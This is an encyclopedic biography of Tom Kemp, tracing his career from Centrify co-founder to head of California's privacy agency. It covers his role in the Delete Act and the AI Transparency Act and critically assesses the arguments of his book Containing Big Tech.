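# Tom Kemp: from Silicon Valley security entrepreneur to California privacy regulator

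## Education and business career, to 2018

Tom Kemp is an American software entrepreneur who became a privacy regulator. He co-founded Centrify, a company whose products control who may log in to an organisation's computers, and ran it for almost 15 years. He then invested and campaigned unpaid for privacy laws before taking charge of California's privacy agency in April 2025. He announced on 24 November 2026 that he was leaving, as Smalley reported in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026). He starts a new job in January.

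The agency's legal name is the California Privacy Protection Agency, but it has used the name CalPrivacy in public since November 2025, when it introduced the name in *CalPrivacy Launches Privacy Tips to Help Californians Protect Their Personal Data* (2025). Voters created the agency in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24. According to the agency's *About CalPrivacy*, a five-member board governs it, and the executive staff carry out the board's policies and handle daily operations.

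CalPrivacy enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA). The law lets California residents ask a business what personal information it holds about them, have errors corrected, have some of the information deleted, and forbid the business from selling their information. They can also restrict how it uses sensitive details such as precise location or genetic data. According to the California Attorney General's guide *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, the law covers for-profit businesses that have gross revenue above $25 million a year, deal in the personal information of 100,000 or more Californians or households, or get at least half their revenue from selling such information. Residents can sue only over certain data breaches. Only the Attorney General or CalPrivacy can act against a business for other violations, so the law's effect depends heavily on how those two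 offices choose to enforce it.

Much of Kemp's later work concerns data brokers. Under section 1798.99.80 of the California Civil Code, a company is a data broker if it knowingly gathers personal details about people who have no direct relationship with it and sells those details to others. The definition excludes companies to the extent that federal laws on credit reporting and financial privacy already cover them. The California Privacy Protection Agency has clarified by rule that a direct relationship requires the person to intend to deal with the business. A company with millions of customers can therefore still be a data broker if it sells information about them that it gathered elsewhere. The CCPA's original design fits brokers badly because the right to delete covers information that a business collected from the person making the request, and a broker usually gets its records from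 someone else.

### Michigan and the Civil War

Kemp studied computer science and history at the University of Michigan. Official accounts differ on whether he earned one degree or two. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) listed a single Bachelor of Science in both subjects when it announced his appointment, but its later biography of him lists "bachelor's degrees". Both his parents had majored in history at Michigan and both his brothers took history degrees, he told Infosecurity Magazine in *Centrify CEO Tom Kemp*. He added computer science because he liked mathematics and doubted that history would pay the bills. He still considered himself "more of a history person" and credited the liberal arts with the communication skills he used as a manager.

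According to the same interview, Cambridge University Press published his senior thesis, a study of how the Civil War affected American society and its economy. This is almost certainly "Community and War: The Civil War Experience of Two New Hampshire Towns", a chapter of nearly fifty pages in *Toward a Social History of the American Civil War: Exploratory Essays*, which the historian Maris Vinovskis edited and Cambridge published in 1990. The identification rests on the match of name, subject and publisher. A later article, *Rethinking the American Civil War, Through the Eyes of a Teenager*, lists the chapter's author in its bibliography as Thomas R. Kemp, the same name that the future regulator's employer used for him in its filings. His age also fits, since Vinovskis (1990) says in the book's *Introduction* that scholars in their twenties and thirties wrote its six new essays, and Kemp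 was then about 24.

The towns were Claremont and Newport, one zealously Republican and the other moderately Democratic, so comparing them could test whether party loyalty shaped a community's response to the war. Ferch, reviewing *Toward a Social History of the American Civil War*, reported that Kemp found very similar reactions in both. Each town supported the war eagerly at the start, largely because its people understood the cause in local terms, as a challenge to their personal honour and liberty. Ferch also read the chapter as confirming Vinovskis's findings on Newburyport, Massachusetts, where the poor, the unskilled and the foreign-born had not served in disproportionate numbers. The work is unusually substantial for an undergraduate, and other historians of New England towns have continued to cite it.

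### From Oracle to NetIQ

Kemp joined Oracle, the database company, where he became, by his own description, an expert at tuning its databases for speed. He stayed less than four years, then moved to the first of several start-ups. The best evidence for the dates is NetIQ's *Form 10-K* (2001), the annual report the company filed with the US securities regulator when Kemp was one of its executives.

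| Period | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Until mid-1992 | Oracle | Various consulting and marketing positions |
| July 1992 to July 1993 | EcoSystems | Manager of system engineers |
| August 1993 to March 1995 | Compuware | Manager of systems engineers |
| April to November 1995 | Compuware | Director of product management |
| January 1996 to April 1997 | NetIQ | Director of products |
| May 1997 to May 2000 | NetIQ | Vice president, marketing |
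| May to November 2000 | NetIQ | Vice president, products |
| From November 2000 | NetIQ | Senior vice president, products |

At EcoSystems, Compuware and NetIQ, Kemp worked with much the same people, selling tools to the staff who keep corporate computers running. EcoSystems, whose founders included the engineers Ching-Fa Hwang and Her-Daw Che, made software for managing client/server systems, in which many desktop machines draw on shared central ones. Compuware, a larger software company, bought EcoSystems in August 1993, and Kemp, Hwang and Che moved with the business. Hwang and Che left to start NetIQ in mid-1995, and Kemp followed a few months later. NetIQ and Compuware later fought and settled a legal claim over intellectual property.

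Kemp is best described as an early employee of NetIQ, although he has called himself a co-founder and the trade press has repeated the claim. According to the company's securities filing, NetIQ was founded in June 1995, when Kemp was still at Compuware, and he joined in January 1996 as director of products. The filing describes Hwang and Che as co-founders, but not Kemp. Modest drafting is unlikely to explain the omission, since the same pages credit three other executives with founding or co-founding companies that NetIQ had bought. Infosecurity Magazine reported that NetIQ grew from four people to more than 1,500 during Kemp's eight years there, which would make him one of its first few employees, and technology companies often use "co-founder" loosely for people who join that early. On dates, the filing deserves more weight than a magazine profile written years later, because errors in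 a securities filing expose the company to liability.

NetIQ sold software for managing Windows servers. A large company in the late 1990s might have hundreds of them running its e-mail, databases and websites, and few people who knew how to keep them working. One group of NetIQ's products tested networks and helped customers move to new versions of Windows. Another monitored running systems and raised an alarm when an application failed or an intruder got in. The field sales staff targeted organisations of roughly Fortune 1000 size with at least 100 Windows servers, and a sale usually took 90 to 180 days.

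NetIQ went public in July 1999 and sold more shares that December. In May 2000 it bought two other software makers, Mission Critical Software and Ganymede Software. Mission Critical's head of marketing took over that job at the combined company, and Kemp moved from marketing to products. In September 2000 NetIQ signed a licensing agreement with Microsoft, expecting $175.0 million in revenue over three years. Microsoft used the technology as the basis for Microsoft Operations Manager, its program for monitoring Windows servers. A year later, after the technology crash, NetIQ shares held by outside investors were still worth about $1.05 billion.

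In March 2001 NetIQ acquired WebTrends, whose software analysed the behaviour of website visitors, a purchase that looks odd beside Kemp's later career in privacy regulation. NetIQ advertised the ability to combine visitor data with an organisation's other records. Kemp was senior vice president of products at the time, but an executive who had come from WebTrends ran the division.

### Centrify and the problem of many logins

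Kemp's last position at NetIQ was senior vice president of corporate development and strategy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Opening Windows*. He then became an entrepreneur-in-residence at Mayfield, a venture capital firm. This role gives a founder a base while he looks for his next company and gives the firm an early chance to invest in it. In March 2004 he founded Centrify with Adam Au and Paul Moore. Au, who ran engineering, had already started and sold two companies. Kemp became president and chief executive of Centrify, which he later said was his first venture into security.

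The idea came from NetIQ. Most large organisations ran Active Directory, Microsoft's central record of users, computers and permissions. When an employee signs in to an office PC, Active Directory, rather than the PC, checks the password and confirms that the account is still valid. Administrators can also use a feature called Group Policy to write a setting once, such as a minimum password length, and apply it to every Windows machine.

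None of this extended beyond Windows. Unix and Linux machines, which often held a company's most important databases, traditionally kept their own lists of users, as did many applications. One person could have a dozen user names and passwords, and no single place showed everything that person could access. Kemp bet that customers, having already paid for Active Directory and trained their staff on it, would keep it and pay to extend it to everything else.

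Centrify's first product, DirectControl, did this with an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each Unix or Linux machine. Kemp told Bekker, for *Extending Active Directory* (2005), that it made such a machine "look like a client, like a Windows XP system". An administrator installs the agent and registers the machine in Active Directory, as they would an office PC. Employees then log in with their ordinary Windows user name and password, which the agent checks against Active Directory instead of the local list. If the directory recognises the person and the account is active, the agent opens a session; otherwise it denies access. DirectControl also applied Group Policy settings to non-Windows machines, and it worked with popular Java and web servers.

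The benefit is clearest when an employee leaves. Suppose a company has 30 Linux servers and ten old Unix machines, each with its own list of users, and an engineer with access to all of them resigns. An administrator has to close the engineer's Windows account and then find and close 40 others, some perhaps under different user names. If the administrator misses one, the engineer can still log in to that machine. With an agent on each of the 40 machines, the administrator only has to disable one account. If the engineer then tries to log in to any of the machines, the agent checks Active Directory and the login fails.

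That arrangement has gaps. A session the engineer left open on Friday may stay open until somebody ends it. And if the engineer knew the password to a shared administrator account, disabling their personal account doesn't block their access to the shared one. Closing the second gap later became a separate business.

MIT Technology Review wrote that the product "seems like a no-brainer" for administrators. It added that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 federal law on corporate accounting, had created further demand by leading many listed companies to tighten control over their networks. A company can more easily show an auditor which people can alter its financial records if it has one directory instead of 40 lists.

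Vintela, a Utah company, shipped a competing product before Centrify did and took an investment from Microsoft in 2004. According to Bekker, Centrify changed Unix and Linux machines to behave like Windows clients, while Vintela extended Active Directory to handle non-Windows machines. He expected Centrify to do well in companies that already leaned towards Microsoft, and Vintela to do better where systems were more mixed and Microsoft had less credibility. Al Gillen of the research firm IDC, whom Bekker quoted, likewise saw DirectControl as a good fit for companies with a few Linux or Unix servers and no plan to get rid of them. Customers could also build their own system from open-source tools or buy software that copied account details between directories. Kemp said the market would be large enough for several vendors. Quest Software bought Vintela in May 2005.

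Centrify released the first version of DirectControl in February 2005, eleven months after its founding, and the second that August. On 9 August 2005 it raised $14 million in a round led by Invesco Private Capital and joined by Mayfield and Accel Partners, bringing its total funding to more than $20 million. Over the company's life Kemp raised more than $90 million, according to his biography on *Tom Kemp*, a guest page of the podcast Serious Privacy, and later investors included Samsung, Fortinet and the Japanese telephone company Docomo.

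### Cloud logins, privileged access and the sale

By the time of his interview with Infosecurity Magazine, Kemp was describing the same problem on a larger scale, with iPhones, iPads and a growing number of applications added to the old Unix machines. He wanted them to work as a single system for identifying users, controlling what they could do, and recording what they did. Centrify's later products developed from these three aims.

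Cloud applications, such as a sales or payroll service that employees use through a browser, needed a different technique because they run on another company's machines, where the customer cannot install an agent. With a cloud login service, the employee signs in once, and the service then sends each application a digitally signed message confirming the employee's identity, so the application never handles the password. When the employee leaves, the company disables that one login, and the service stops confirming the employee's identity to the applications.

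Privileged access management protects the shared administrator accounts that DirectControl's basic design left exposed. These accounts can read or change anything on a machine, so a thief who obtains one needs no other. Products of this kind typically lock the passwords in a vault and lend them out for a limited time, so administrators who leave the company don't take a working password with them. Many also record what the borrower does.

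Neither technique helps when a swindler tricks an honest employee into doing the damage. In August 2016 Kemp published an article on this subject, "Social Engineering Fraud: A Case Study", which Risk Management Magazine's author page, *Tom Kemp*, described as a software chief executive's firsthand account of his company's fight against scammers. Social engineering means deceiving people to get money or access. In a common version, the swindler poses as the chief executive and e-mails the finance department to ask for an urgent payment. The employee who sends the money has logged in properly and is authorised to make payments, so login software does not stop the transfer. The defence is an office procedure, such as telephoning the supposed sender before paying.

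The evidence for Centrify's size rests largely on Kemp's word. According to his biography at Serious Privacy, the company had annual revenue above $100 million and more than 2,000 enterprise customers, including over 60 percent of the Fortune 50, the 50 largest American companies by revenue. VoiceAmerica, another broadcaster, gives the same customer figures in nearly the same words on its page *Tom Kemp*, so the two count as one source, most likely Kemp himself. Customer totals for Centrify also vary between accounts, as they tend to when companies count subsidiaries or users of free versions differently. Both biographies call Kemp "the founder", while CalPrivacy's calls him "co-founder".

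Kemp had told Infosecurity Magazine that he did not build companies to flip them. He expected Centrify to be sold eventually, and thought a stock market flotation highly unlikely because investors' requirements were so high and still rising. Thoma Bravo, a private equity firm that specialises in software, bought a majority stake in 2018. It separated Centrify's two newer products, moving the cloud login service into a new company, Idaptive, and leaving privileged access management with Centrify. Kemp ceased to be chief executive when the split took effect on 1 January 2019.

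Official biographies often describe Centrify as "now Delinea". Later owners merged it with a competitor, Thycotic, in 2021 and adopted the Delinea name in 2022, three years after Kemp left.

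## Angel investor and volunteer adviser on privacy laws, 2019 to 2025

After Centrify, Kemp invested in other people's start-ups. From 2020 he also worked unpaid on privacy legislation, first on a ballot measure and then on bills.

### Angel investments

Kemp and Adam Au, one of his Centrify co-founders, were angel investors under the name Kemp Au Ventures, buying small stakes in young companies. Their Dealroom profile says that they invest their own money and are not a venture capital fund.

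Biographies of Kemp differ on how many companies he has invested in. His own *About Tom* gives "over ten", AbeBooks "over a dozen" and Tech Policy Press "over 15", all of which could be true. Kemp's *Angel Investments*, last updated in November 2024, lists 14 current holdings and nine past ones. He had stopped investing by then. Three of the past holdings are NetIQ, Centrify and Centrify's spin-off Idaptive, which leaves 20 companies that he had neither founded nor worked for. The list is self-reported and omits amounts and returns.

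VoiceAmerica describes the focus of Kemp's investing as privacy and cybersecurity, and a little over half of his current holdings fit that description. Secuvy finds and classifies sensitive data, Privaini assesses companies' privacy risks for cyber insurers, and Holistic AI sells software for governing AI systems. But Kemp also backed Speechlab, which automates dubbing, Numero, which makes fundraising software for political candidates, and an AI assistant for car repair shops in Poland. Ping Identity bought one of his past investments, the login software maker Singular Key, in 2021. Opponents of the Delete Act later used another past investment, Atlas Data Privacy, as an argument against him.

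### Proposition 24

Kemp prepared for his second career by taking eight online courses on privacy, which he said took more than 100 hours, and by blogging about European and Californian law. In *Why I am Voting Yes on Prop 24*, published in July 2020, Kemp (2020) explained his support for the measure as an "independent voice". He had given $500 to the group behind it but had no other tie to the campaign. He soon became a full-time volunteer, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). His volunteer advising began in August, about three months before the election, according to The Org, a site of professional profiles.

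Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, led the campaign through his group Californians for Consumer Privacy. The group had already collected 629,000 signatures for a 2018 privacy initiative, and the legislature responded by passing the CCPA. Proposition 24 rewrote that law in several ways:

- Californians could stop a business from sharing their data for targeted advertising as well as from selling it. Advertising companies had argued that handing over data without a cash payment was not a sale.
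- They could have errors corrected and restrict the use of sensitive information.
- Businesses could collect only what they reasonably needed for a stated purpose, and keep it only as long as they needed it.
- Businesses lost their guaranteed chance to fix a violation before paying a penalty, as Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)* explains, and fines for misusing children's data rose.
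- A new agency, now CalPrivacy, would write detailed rules, including rules on automated decisions.

The measure also allows the legislature to amend it by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy.

Privacy and civil liberties groups split over Proposition 24. KQED listed Consumer Reports and Common Sense in favour, and the Consumer Federation of California, Media Alliance and some chapters of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) against. In California's official voter guide, officers of the ACLU of California, the California Alliance for Retired Americans and Color of Change objected that the drafters had worked "behind closed doors" and taken advice from technology companies. They said the measure would give companies like Facebook more power. Opponents also disliked "pay for privacy", which means giving better terms to customers who let a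 business use their data. The CCPA already allowed some of this, and Proposition 24 expressly protected loyalty schemes.

The campaign replied partly by attacking its opponents' motives. Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Zucked Author McNamee Endorses Prop 24* quoted Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor turned critic, who suggested that funding from internet platforms might have impaired the ACLU's objectivity. This did not address the complaint about loyalty schemes. McNamee also made a better argument, that voters could accept an imperfect text as a next step because lawmakers could later strengthen the measure but not undermine it. The measure passed in November 2020 with more than 9.3 million votes, about 56 percent of the total.

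Kemp helped persuade voters but had no part in writing the initiative. Supporters had already gathered over 900,000 signatures when he wrote his July post, and nobody can redraft an initiative after that stage. His biographies, including an earlier one at the IAPP, credit him with "leading the campaign marketing efforts", while Duball (2025), in *CPPA executive director offers window into agency's priorities*, calls him a volunteer policy adviser on the initiative. The first description probably comes from Kemp himself. It is plausible, since he was a former chief executive who had once run marketing at NetIQ, but how many votes the marketing won is unknown.

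### How the Delete Act works

A 2019 California law, AB 1202, had required data brokers to register with the Attorney General, who published their names and addresses, which let residents contact them. Greisz (2025) calls this the "transparency model", in which lawmakers assumed that people would use their rights against brokers once they knew the brokers existed.

This was unworkable in practice. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 362* (2023), 496 brokers were registered in May 2023. Some took requests through a web form, others by telephone, e-mail or post. In *Introducing the California Delete Act*, Kemp (2023) estimated that sending requests to 500 brokers, at half an hour each, would take one person 250 hours. A deletion request covered only the data a broker held that day, so anyone who finished would have to start again. The CCPA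 also did not clearly require brokers to delete information they had bought from others.

The Delete Act, SB 362, replaces those hundreds of requests with one. A resident submits a free request through a state website, now called DROP, and can leave out brokers whose services they want to keep. Each broker must check the system at least every 45 days, delete the matching records and tell its contractors to do the same. A broker that cannot verify a request must still treat it as an instruction not to sell or share that person's data. After the first deletion, the broker must keep deleting new information about the person and may not sell it in the meantime. This continuing duty is the largest change because brokers constantly buy new records.

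| Date | What the Delete Act requires |
|---|---|
| 31 January each year | Brokers register with the privacy agency and disclose whether they collect data on minors, precise location or reproductive health |
| 1 January 2026 | The agency has the deletion system ready |
| 1 August 2026 | Brokers begin processing requests, at least every 45 days |
| 1 January 2028 | Independent audits of brokers begin, repeated every three years |

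A broker owes $200 for each day it fails to register and $200 per day for each deletion request it fails to carry out. Ignoring 1,000 requests for 30 days could bring a fine of $6 million. A broker must also hand over an audit report within five business days if the agency asks for it.

Even after a deletion request, brokers may keep data for purposes that the CCPA already exempts, such as complying with a legal obligation, but may not then use it for marketing. A request also does not erase information lawfully taken from government records, because the CCPA does not count it as personal information.

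### The fight over the bill

Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from the San Francisco Peninsula, was the bill's author. His 2022 bill, SB 1059, would have made brokers disclose more and moved their registry to the privacy agency, but it died in committee. SB 362 revived those proposals and added the single deletion request, which came from a bipartisan federal bill that Senators Jon Ossoff and Bill Cassidy introduced in February 2022. Kemp acknowledged the federal model and also cited a 2019 article in which Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called for a "data-broker clearinghouse".

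Advertising and data companies fought the bill hard. They pointed out that banks use brokers' data to check for fraud and money laundering, police use it to find witnesses, and welfare agencies use it to trace parents who owe child support. Small businesses buy lists of likely customers that they could not assemble themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *California could make it easier to scrub your personal data* (2023) quoted Chris Oswald of the Association of National Advertisers, who feared that consumers would not "fully recognize what all that means" when they pressed the button. The California Chamber of Commerce said that the CCPA and the existing registry already gave people what they needed.

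Supporters answered that the right to delete is of little use if nobody has time to exercise it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 362* (2023) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta, who called individual requests "practically impossible for even the most dedicated consumers" and pointed to the gap in the CCPA's right to delete. Concern about reproductive rights made the argument more urgent. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, and a few weeks earlier the news site Motherboard had bought a week of data on visits to more than 600 Planned Parenthood locations for just over $160. The Office of Senator Josh Becker also announced that the privacy agency, which would have to run the system, supported the bill.

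Industry did win changes. The April version barred brokers from collecting more data about anyone who had requested deletion. Opponents called this unworkable, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 362* (2023) records that Becker agreed to let brokers collect new data as long as they regularly deleted it. Advertisers complained that an all-or-nothing request was a "very blunt instrument", and in June the Assembly committee proposed letting people exclude chosen brokers and reverse their requests. The interval between deletions later grew from 31 to 45 days.

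Two objections remained, both from the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents credit bureaus and background-check companies. Its *Floor Alert* (2023) warned that fraudsters could pose as consumers or their agents. That worry was reasonable in 2023, because the bill required verifiable requests but left the agency to work out how to verify them. The CDIA also said that the bill would help large technology companies, because social networks and search engines would not have to register. That is largely correct, because Google and Facebook deal directly with their users. But users know that those companies exist and can send them a request, which they could not easily do with brokers.

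The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 8 in May 2023, and the Assembly passed it by 52 to 14 in September. Every vote against it came from a Republican, although Kemp had presented it as a bipartisan idea. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 362*, 2023).

### Kemp's share of the credit, and his investments

On 11 April 2023, Kemp wrote that he had proposed the bill to Becker and then drafted it with Emory Roane, policy counsel at the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group. Later accounts describe Kemp's role less precisely. His AbeBooks biography says "co-drafting", *About Tom* says "advising and contributing", and the California Privacy Protection Agency called it a "key advisory role" when it hired him.

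None of the three legislative analyses, from April, June and September 2023, mentions Kemp. They name Becker as author and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse as sponsor, the California term for the outside group that brings a bill to a legislator. The September analysis adds Californians for Consumer Privacy as a second sponsor. Kemp's absence is weak evidence against him, because such documents list organisations and seldom record who wrote the first draft. Press accounts support him in general terms. Pluribus News' *California's Delete Act gains steam in more states* reported that he worked with Becker to develop the act, and LexisNexis (2025), whose parent business is a registered data broker, said much the same. His opponents took him seriously enough that the CDIA's file on the bill links to 13 of his blog posts.

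Kemp very probably brought Becker the proposal and helped write the first version. He said so publicly while the bill was pending and named two people who could have contradicted him. But the deletion request came from Congress, the stronger registry came from Becker's earlier bill, and several important provisions came from amendments that Becker and the committees negotiated. It is therefore fair to call Kemp a co-drafter of the original bill, but not the author of the Delete Act.

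Grimes (2023), in *Bill to Allow Consumers to Wipe Their Online Data Benefits Special Interests*, an editorial in the California Globe, alleged that Kemp stood to profit from the bill as an investor in Atlas and DeleteMe, which remove people's data for a fee. The bill let a consumer appoint an "authorized agent" to request deletion, and such companies could sell that service. Kemp's list of his investments includes Atlas, without a date, but not DeleteMe. Duball later wrote that Kemp had supported "multiple companies with data deletion services".

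The editorial wrongly says that Kemp sponsored both the bill and the CCPA, and it gives no figure for his stake. Still, the conflict of interest was worth raising. DeleteMe backed the bill, and its head of research told the Los Angeles Times that it would make the company's work easier. On the other hand, a free state service gives people less reason to pay for a private one, as Kemp argued in his post introducing the bill. That post compared the planned website favourably with paid removal services but did not mention Atlas. If he already held the stake, he should have disclosed it there.

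### Texas, AI labels and a second broker bill

Kemp also advised on Texas SB 2105, which became law in 2023. It requires brokers to register with the state and protect their data with a security programme, but it has no equivalent of California's single deletion request. Kemp had worked with Texas Appleseed, an advocacy group that wanted Texas to have such a request. The Texas Senate commended him in 2024 for his unpaid work, as did the California Senate, but neither commendation establishes how much of any bill he wrote.

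His next California project with Becker concerned fake images and recordings. The AI Transparency Act, SB 942 of 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly available in California and have more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and audio, but not text. A provider must embed a hidden marker in its system's output that gives the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool that checks whether its system made or altered a file. Someone who receives a suspicious video can upload it to the tool, which looks for the marker. Each provider's tool only has to detect that provider's own output, so a negative result does not prove that the video is real.

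A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the marking function. If it learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026. The amendment also requires large online platforms to show users such origin data from 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices to offer similar markers from 2028.

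Kemp's role in this law is harder to establish than his role in the Delete Act. The Org credits him with "proposing and co-drafting" it, while his own website says only that he "collaborated with advocacy groups and legislative leaders". The website's wording is safer, because no account as detailed as his April 2023 post supports The Org's claim.

In early 2025 he was helping Becker with SB 361, which makes brokers disclose whether they collect more kinds of sensitive data, including citizenship status, union membership and sexual orientation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 361* names Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, as the sponsor. Newsom signed the bill that October, when Kemp was already running the agency that would enforce it.

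## The argument of Containing Big Tech

Kemp (2023) set out the wider argument behind his bills in *Containing Big Tech*. Fast Company Press published the book on 22 August 2023, a few weeks before the California Assembly passed the Delete Act. It is about Meta, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Kemp credits them with products that improve people's lives, but thinks they have become a threat to civil rights, the economy and democracy. In the Serious Privacy podcast episode *Big tech in a small world*, he told host Paul Breitbarth that he wanted a book he could give to his uncle or "an average politician" instead of 500 articles.

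Kemp argues that Big Tech companies collect too much sensitive data and use AI to process it in ways that keep people hooked or treat them unfairly. Because these companies dominate their markets, he argues, no rival forces them to behave better. He gives three chapters to data, four to AI and one to competition, and ends each with a "road map" of remedies.

### Collecting too much data

Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, and the more they know about each person, the more precisely they can target ads. They draw on what Kemp calls "data exhaust", the record of searches, purchases and movements that people leave when they use phones and websites. That record becomes more dangerous when someone wants it for another purpose. Kemp's main example is abortion, because location and search data could become evidence against a woman in a state that bans it.

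Kemp tested Google's promise to log less about sensitive places by making appointments at abortion clinics, visiting drugstores and shopping online. Google recorded his activity and location about every six minutes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Book review* (2023). One person's test cannot establish how Google treats everyone, but it shows that the company was still collecting the kind of data a prosecutor might want.

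Kemp's argument about identity theft is less convincing. He blames the over-collection of personal data for a rise in cases recorded by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, from about 650,000 in 2019 to over 1.4 million in 2021. But the pandemic began in 2020, and criminals used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits on a huge scale.

Kemp recommends that individuals block trackers, for instance by turning on Apple's App Tracking Transparency, which makes iPhone apps request permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and sites. He recommends that lawmakers adopt a federal privacy law and an opt-out preference signal. Users would turn the signal on once, and their browsers would then send it to every site they visit as a request not to sell or share their data, sparing them repeated cookie notices. The signal does not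 reach data brokers, because most people never visit their sites, so Kemp wanted people to be able to use a single deletion request for brokers, which is the idea behind the Delete Act.

### How AI turns data into harm

Some of the harms Kemp describes come from automated decisions. An AI system trained on past lending or hiring records can repeat the discrimination in them, even if it isn't given an applicant's race. Kemp calls one result "digital redlining", after the old practice of refusing loans to whole Black neighbourhoods. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision, let alone why.

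Other harms come from systems that choose what people see. A recommendation system predicts which video will keep a viewer watching, shows it, and uses the viewer's reaction to make the next prediction. Kemp's *Falling Down Rabbit Holes*, an excerpt from the chapter on children, describes a 2021 experiment in which Wall Street Journal reporters programmed a few dozen accounts to browse TikTok as 13- to 15-year-olds. TikTok showed one account, registered to a 13-year-old, 569 videos about drug use. It showed the accounts a total of more than 100 videos recommending pornography sites.

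The experiment is good evidence of what TikTok showed young users, but not of how the videos affected them. To show harm, Kemp relies partly on leaked research in which Meta's staff warned that Instagram could send struggling teenagers into a "downward spiral". He also cites a 57 percent rise in the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 between 2007 and 2018, though he grants that many factors contributed. The rise is weak evidence about Instagram in particular, because the app launched only in 2010.

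His claim that Meta's systems polarise voters is weaker still. In July 2023, academics working with Meta reported that changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months around the 2020 election barely affected their political attitudes. When SiliconANGLE asked about research that Meta had partly funded, Kemp objected that the company "framed the context and provided the data". That is a fair reason to treat the findings cautiously, but not evidence that the feeds do change attitudes. He also pointed out that the platforms tell advertisers they can influence people, then deny having influence when something goes wrong.

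### The duties Kemp would impose on AI

Kemp, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt first published by Engadget, takes up a suggestion from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru that AI needs something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He proposes several duties and rights:

- Companies would assess the impact of AI systems used in areas such as housing, employment and credit, and send the assessments to the FTC. Two federal bills, the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, contained versions of this idea.
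- People would have a right to know when an automated system affected them and how it reached its result, and a right to object.
- Anyone harmed by an AI system could sue.
- Websites with a lot of AI-generated text and images would carry something like a food label, telling readers which material came from a machine.
- AI would have certifications comparable to those for accountants and audited accounts, along with industry standards and codes of conduct.

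These proposals are weaker than the comparison with the FDA suggests. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new medicine, whereas Kemp asks AI companies only to submit an assessment. An assessment protects people only if the FTC reads it and can act on it. The right to sue is probably the most important proposal, because it would not depend on a busy regulator. It is also one of the hardest to pass. Kemp told Serious Privacy that private lawsuits were one of the two big sticking points in federal privacy legislation.

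For children, he would go further and regulate product design. Autoplay and notifications would be off by default, and apps could no longer reward a child for using them every day. Companies would audit their AI systems for harm to children and give outside researchers access to data. His model is Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which California copied in 2022. He credits the British code with changes such as YouTube turning off autoplay for under-18s. But he is wrong to cite a planned £27 million fine against TikTok as enforcement of the code. The regulator eventually fined TikTok £12.7 million, for conduct that predated the code.

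NetChoice, a trade group that represents companies including Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged California's version in court in December 2022. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment probably barred the state from making companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The ruling is a serious problem for Kemp's proposals on social media, but it matters less for his proposals on lending and hiring, where an assessment would examine a decision about someone rather than the speech that reaches them.

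### From the book to the AI Transparency Act

After 2023, Kemp's list of dangers grew, but the one AI law he worked on covered only a small part of his programme. In August 2023 he told Ahmed (2023), on a podcast episode also called *Containing Big Tech*, that people refused a loan without human involvement should be able to object, as European law allows. He also wanted people to know whether they were talking to a human or a chatbot. The AI Transparency Act of 2024 contains neither right. It adopts his labelling proposal, but puts markers in individual files, whereas the book proposed labels on websites. An earlier version would also have covered text, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

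Kemp was most enthusiastic about the law's detection tools. He said in the California State Senate's *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content* that providers would have to let other companies' software connect to these tools, creating "an ecosystem of tools and technology". A browser or social network could then run many providers' checks at once, so users would not have to guess which system had made a suspicious video.

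Techdirt discussed Kemp's testimony for the bill and thought the bill unlikely to reduce abuse. Omaar (2024) argued in *California's AI Transparency Law Is a Misstep Other States Should Avoid* that the law rests on a misunderstanding of both AI and how people respond to deceptive media. Both were criticising the legislation, not the book, but their doubts apply equally to the labels the book proposes. A swindler can choose a system that adds no marker, and Kemp's ecosystem would not detect the result. The law is more useful for confirming that a file came from a large provider than for exposing someone determined to deceive.

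In his interview with Olear in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Will Not Be Televised*, after the law had passed, Kemp put much more weight on jobs than he had before. He suggested that AI could automate 30 or 40 percent of what some lawyers do. A contract that once took three hours to review, at $750 an hour, might need only 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. He feared that the gains would go to the people at the top, as he thought they had in earlier waves of automation, and that this inequality would help authoritarian politicians. He also warned about schoolchildren making fake nude images of classmates, and about criminals using AI.

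Kemp had already raised the question of jobs in the book, but his answer was thin. He called for better education and training without saying what people should train for. He warned, rightly, that not everyone could become a software developer and that AI was learning to write software too.

### Market power

Kemp argues that network effects help keep customers from leaving Big Tech companies. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so someone who prefers a rival's privacy policy may stay because their friends do. A company can also discourage people from leaving by making its service work badly with other services. Kemp told Serious Privacy that such companies are "too big to care", because no competitor pushes them to improve privacy or security.

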